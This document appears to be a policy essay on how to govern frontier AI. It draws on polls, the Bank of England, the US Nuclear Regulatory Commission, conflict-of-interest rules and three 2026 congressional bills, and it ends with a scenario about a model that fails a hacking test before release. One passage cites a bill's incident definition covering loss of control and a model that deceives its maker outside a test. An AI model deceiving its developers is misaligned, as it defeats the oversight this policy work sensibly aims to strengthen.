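Most surveys about AI find that people want independent oversight of it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by a Democratic-aligned organisation, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI.

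In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to TechRound, 89% of respondents to a nationally representative British poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

"Independent" can mean independent of companies, politicians or both, and most people would approve of independence in any of these senses. Neither of the last two polls shows that the public wants a regulator that ministers cannot dismiss.

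Surveys that name specific institutions are more useful. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked American adults who should decide how AI systems that match experts or surpass humans are developed. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked in the top three, and the companies developing AI came fourth.

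Survey answers also depend on the options offered. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked 2,000 American adults which of six arrangements they would trust to manage powerful AI: the US government, another country's government, a company, a public-private partnership, a group of countries, or nobody. Respondents strongly favoured oversight, but none of the six options was an independent expert body, so the survey could not have detected the preference that Navigator Research found.

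Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, not whom they trusted to regulate it. Distrust of AI companies exceeded trust by 14 points, and the federal government had a wider gap. Someone could reasonably trust a company to use its own product sensibly and still want somebody else to inspect it.

Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. In 2024, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, including 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Democrats had become the more sceptical party by February 2026, after the change of president. A nonpartisan head might make trust in an AI oversight body depend less on elections.

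But Democrats and Republicans also differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, according to a nationally representative survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). The survey found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but scientists who lead a regulator might lose more of their standing with one party if they oppose a president on AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that people in Southeast Asia trust their governments to regulate AI the most, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Southeast Asian governments therefore probably have less reason to appoint an expert leader to gain public trust.

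### Experts from industry

The public usually favors experts from industry less than professors. In 14 of the study's 15 countries, more people preferred a professor to a politician as minister than the reverse. The same was true of business executives in only a handful of countries, including Italy, Poland and Spain. Czechs liked business executives least, perhaps because of Andrej Babiš, a businessman who became prime minister and later faced accusations of fraud.

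Rojon and colleagues also found that people who wanted more expertise in government mostly preferred professors. Business executives appealed more to people who wanted citizens to have a greater say, perhaps because executives seem furthest from the established parties. They cite an American study by VanderMolen in which people much preferred government by independent experts to government by businesspeople, with elected politicians in between.

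The results of the six-country experiment were less clear. Business executives did worse than members of parliament in Germany when respondents chose specialised ministers, and better in Poland when they chose a prime minister. Elsewhere the differences were too fragile to rely on. Panel and colleagues counted the head of a food company as an expert on agriculture, so the 4-point advantage they found for expertise covers candidates who would have overseen their old industry. They did not report whether respondents rewarded this experience less than a professor's.

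The best example of the public accepting an industry figure comes from the Italian experiment. Vittorio Colao, a minister who had once headed the phone company Vodafone, increased support for a plan to improve online services when his name was attached to it. But the researchers described him to respondents as "independent", and almost everyone likes better public services. A former AI executive who proposed to relax testing would probably get less support.

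None of these studies covers the people AI institutes mostly hire. A safety researcher who has left an AI company is both a scientist and a former industry employee, and the public might see them as either. An experiment on the choice of an institute's director could vary whether candidates came from a university, a company's safety team or its management, and whether they had sold any company shares.

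## Rules that divide decisions between experts and politicians

Voters seem to prefer a professor to a business executive as head of a public body, but another view is that the rules surrounding the job matter more than who holds it. These rules determine who sets the goal, who can overrule the person in charge and who has to explain a failure. Chile's hospitals provide some support for this view, since new recruitment rules there brought in better heads. Central banks and nuclear safety regulators are a more direct test, because both have spent decades trying to keep technical decisions away from politicians, and politicians have pressured both.

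### How a central bank splits the work

In 1998 Parliament gave the Bank of England one main duty, to keep prices stable, and left the meaning of "stable" to the government. Each year the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets an inflation target in a public letter. Since 2003 the target has been 2%. A committee of nine then votes on the interest rate, usually eight times a year. The chancellor picks four of the nine from outside the Bank. A Treasury official attends the meetings and may speak but not vote. The Bank publishes how each member voted.

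The Office for National Statistics, not the Bank of England, calculates the inflation figure used to judge the Bank's success. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why it missed, what the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee is doing about it and when the committee expects inflation to return to the target. If inflation is still more than one point off three months later, the governor has to write again.

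Politicians can also take the decision back. In "extreme economic circumstances" the Treasury may give the Bank orders on interest rates, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No chancellor has used the power.

For almost ten years, no Bank of England governor had to write a letter explaining a missed inflation target. Governors have written many since 2007, and inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, but none of them lost the job over it. In Bovens's terms, the letter provides an explanation and a forum but hardly any consequences. New Zealand tried a harsher rule that let the finance minister dismiss the governor for missing the target, but Don Brash kept his job as governor when inflation went slightly over the agreed ceiling in the mid-1990s. Governments are probably reluctant to dismiss someone for a miss that may have been bad luck.

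A 1993 study by the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had experienced lower inflation since the 1950s, without slower growth. Countries whose voters strongly dislike inflation may both make their central banks independent and keep inflation low for other reasons, so independence may explain only part of the difference.

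Turkey shows what can happen when a president ignores the rules. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors in under two years, even though governors had fixed terms. He removed the third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%. The next governor cut rates to 14% by the end of that year, the currency collapsed, and official inflation rose from about 16% to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but Britain's inflation peaked at about an eighth of that level.

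An AI regulator could copy most of this. A minister could set a limit on risk, testers could judge whether a model exceeds it, and someone would have to write a public letter if a model above the limit went on sale. It would be harder to find an equivalent of the inflation figure. The minister could set the limit as a test score, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a network, but within a year most new models might pass every step. A limit on the chance of a disaster would last longer, but testers would have to convert scores into probabilities, which nobody can yet do reliably. Unelected testers would then make much of the real decision, hidden in how they did the conversion.

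### How a nuclear regulator spreads the power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president picks one member as chair, and the law protects members from dismissal without cause. One term ends on 30 June each year, so a president who dismissed nobody would fill four seats in a four-year term and would not have chosen a majority until the third summer.

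American reactors have had one partial meltdown since the commission opened in 1975, at Three Mile Island in 1979. President Carter's inquiry into the accident concluded that nobody was clearly in charge of the five-member commission. It recommended replacing the five members with a single administrator, whom the president could dismiss at any time and whose term would not coincide with the president's. Carter kept the commission and gave its chair more authority. Unclear leadership is also a fair objection to proposals for an AI commission, which would have to act quickly in an emergency too.

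The commission has sometimes been too lenient with the companies it oversees. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost. Fixed terms and party limits could not have prevented this, since no politician was involved.

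Politicians have pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without dismissing its members. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who controlled the commission's budget in the Senate, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the commission eased its rules. The commission soon reorganised its inspections and relied more on figures that the plants report themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without citing any cause for removal that the law accepts. The Supreme Court's ruling on removal has since made such dismissals much harder to challenge.

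An oversight body with several members can be useful even if they have no protection from removal. In 2011 the four other members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two from each party, complained to the White House that its Democratic chair, Gregory Jaczko, had bullied staff and withheld information from the commissioners. Jaczko denied it but announced his resignation the following year. The head of an AI institute has no colleagues of equal rank who could make such a complaint.

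### Choosing a leader in the open

Selection rules try to solve the problem earlier, by keeping unsuitable people out. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which invests public money in AI, gave an unusually full account of how it chose its managing partner. According to its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), recruitment took three months and five stages and drew more than 60 candidates. The unit called many of the candidates' former colleagues. Ministers had no part in the choice, and the interviewers were members of the unit, other civil servants and "external industry experts".

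This answers the suspicion that a minister gave the job to a friend, but it is less informative about money. Ashman steps back from any decision that might involve "real or perceived conflicts" with her personal or financial interests, under arrangements she agreed with the department's top official. The declaration does not name those interests, including the companies she has a stake in, and it leaves out whether she has sold anything and who takes her place when she steps back. It also does not identify the industry experts, who might work for companies that want the unit's money. Some of the interviewers were also going to work for the person they chose.

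A member of Parliament asked about this in May 2026, mentioning Ashman's earlier career in venture capital and her personal connections. Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), by repeating the declaration almost word for word and explaining who decides what. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for them. An investment committee, which Ashman chairs, chooses the investments up to a set limit. The committee reports each month to the board of a government-owned company and to a separate strategy board.

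That division resembles the Bank of England's, but its results take longer to judge. Inflation figures come out every month, while a bad investment in a young company may take ten years to show. Until then, Parliament can judge little except whether the process was fair, so the missing names matter more than they would at a central bank. Burnham abolished the department two months after it agreed the arrangements, which is a good reason to publish such agreements in full.

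### Selling, stepping aside and waivers

Once an official with a conflict of interest is in the job, governments have three remedies. The official can sell the investment, step aside from decisions that affect it, or get permission to carry on.

American officials who have to sell investments can postpone the tax on their gains if they move the money into something neutral, such as government bonds or a broad fund. That could matter a great deal to someone whose AI shares have multiplied in value. But people who worked at private AI companies often can't sell their shares freely, because the company decides when staff may trade. A government that wants to fill a post quickly might therefore need to accept a delay in the sale, and the official would have to stay out of matters involving the company until it went through.

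Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, requires no sacrifice from the official, but it works only if somebody else can decide without asking what the official wants. Outsiders also have to take a recusal on trust if the agency doesn't publish a list of the meetings the official missed.

American law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but the person who appointed them can grant a waiver after finding the interest too small to affect their judgement. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, waivers for both subjects after he had sold some of his holdings. The letters were public, so critics could argue about them. But the person granting a waiver has usually already decided to hire the official. Giving the power to someone outside the chain of command, such as an ethics office, would be safer.

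Restrictions on the jobs public employees can take after leaving government have had modest effects. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 across American states, which adopted such laws at different times. The laws covered public employees in general and rarely mentioned utility regulators, so states probably did not adopt them because of electricity prices, which makes the comparison fairer. Industrial customers paid less for about three years after a law came in, and then prices returned to their earlier trend. The laws did not affect prices for households or shops.

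One explanation Law and Long give is that prices eventually have to cover costs, whatever regulators want. Their other explanation, which is more worrying for AI, is that a regulator who can't go to work for an electricity company may listen more to the next best organised group, in this case large industrial users. They also found lower prices in states that elected their regulators, even after allowing for laws restricting such job moves, though Majone would see those lower prices as a risk to investment.

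### The three bills before Congress

Members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) announced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Representatives Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. According to Targeted News Service, Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

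| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models or their makers | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval before release | Yes |
| What the government could stop | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Any advanced model without approval | Models the commerce secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
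| If the government does nothing | The model can go on sale | The model stays off the market | Releasing a model that fails the standards breaks the law |

All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The July version of FRONTIER creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It suggests this may be an accident of naming, because an earlier draft gave the same duties to the director of the testing centre, whom the department already appointed. Either way, senators would not question one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world before the appointment. Under American law, whoever appoints such an official can normally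 dismiss them too.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also leave some choices to people other than elected politicians. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. But Congress would not decide how to weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of a disaster. Private verifiers would propose methods for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate, and the under secretary would approve or reject them. This is as if Parliament had told the Bank of England to keep prices stable without anyone setting the 2% inflation target.

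Another clause could weaken the law over time. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

The bill is stricter about the verifiers who do the checking. They would have to show they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could lose their licence if a company whose precautions they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had found the fault and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. Panels of experts would advise on licences. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But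 according to PolicyRisk, people could not use freedom of information requests to see the verifiers' reports, and could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

These rules may arrive late. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies will therefore pick their auditors before any law defines independence, and those auditors will be well placed to get the first licences.

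Supporters of the FRONTIER approach argue in Policy Gradients that it uses the industry's own specialists, whom the government would struggle to hire, and reserves Commerce for emergencies. SAFE instead assumes that the government can staff its own evaluation teams. It would also go further than the other bills by letting the testing centre limit how fast companies' models improve and require people to keep overseeing the work. That is a large political choice for an office whose head doesn't need Senate approval. Jacobs responds that the bill sets "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could be stricter. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so elected state officials could still act as a check on a weak federal regulator.

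Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump could veto any of the bills, and his appointees would be the first to run the new office.

### A failed test a week before release

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to release a model, a test shows that the model can break into a well-defended company network without help, an ability the developer's own safety rules list as dangerous. Different people would handle that week under the July text of FRONTIER than under the SAFE AI Act.

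| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The developer and an outside assessor it uses | Government evaluators |
| Who decides | The developer, unless Commerce sees an imminent catastrophe | The commerce secretary |
| Who publishes | Mostly the developer | The government, if the secretary allows it |
| Who answers for the outcome | The developer, then its verifier | The commerce secretary, with the developer liable for harm to others |

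Under FRONTIER, the developer would follow its published framework, which must describe how it uses test results to decide whether to release a model. The verifier would have judged whether the framework was adequate, perhaps months earlier, and might not hear about this test. The developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but a failed test would not count as one, because the definition covers only stolen model weights, actual harm, loss of control and a model that deceives its maker outside a test.

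A determined company could also change its framework on the Tuesday, raising its threshold for dangerous hacking so that the model passed. It would then have 30 days to publish its reasons, so the public might read them more than three weeks after the release. The under secretary's minimum requirements might forbid the change, and a verifier that allowed it would risk its licence. But nobody in government would have to agree before the model went on sale.

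Commerce could still intervene by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending". The developer's lawyers would reply that its safeguards block such requests and that the model can't endanger anyone until people can use it. Officials would have a few days to decide whether they could defeat those arguments in court.

SAFE would put government evaluators on site, so they would probably know about the failure on the first day. The model would not meet the standard, and the secretary could block it. Voters would know whose decision it was. They could not remove the secretary, but Congress could call the secretary to a hearing within days, and the president would have to defend the decision or replace the secretary.

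The secretary would also come under pressure, because the same department promotes American AI and the developer would point out that a rival was about to release something similar. The regulators at Davis-Besse gave way when less money was at stake than a frontier developer would lose in a month. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, test results mattered less than influence with the president. If the secretary let the model through, the evaluators might not be allowed to publish their objections, since White House officials had already told the testing centre once to stop its reports.

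Timing could also leave the evaluators out. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law. Until then, the secretary could issue emergency orders but would have no new standards to measure the model against. The secretary would rely on the developer's word or on voluntary testing.

A rule borrowed from the Bank of England would help under either bill. Any official who let a model go on sale after it had failed a test would have to write to Congress within a few days, giving the result and the reasons for the decision. The official would also have to publish the letter, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. For this to work, FRONTIER would have to require an official to decide whether such a model can be sold, which it currently does not.
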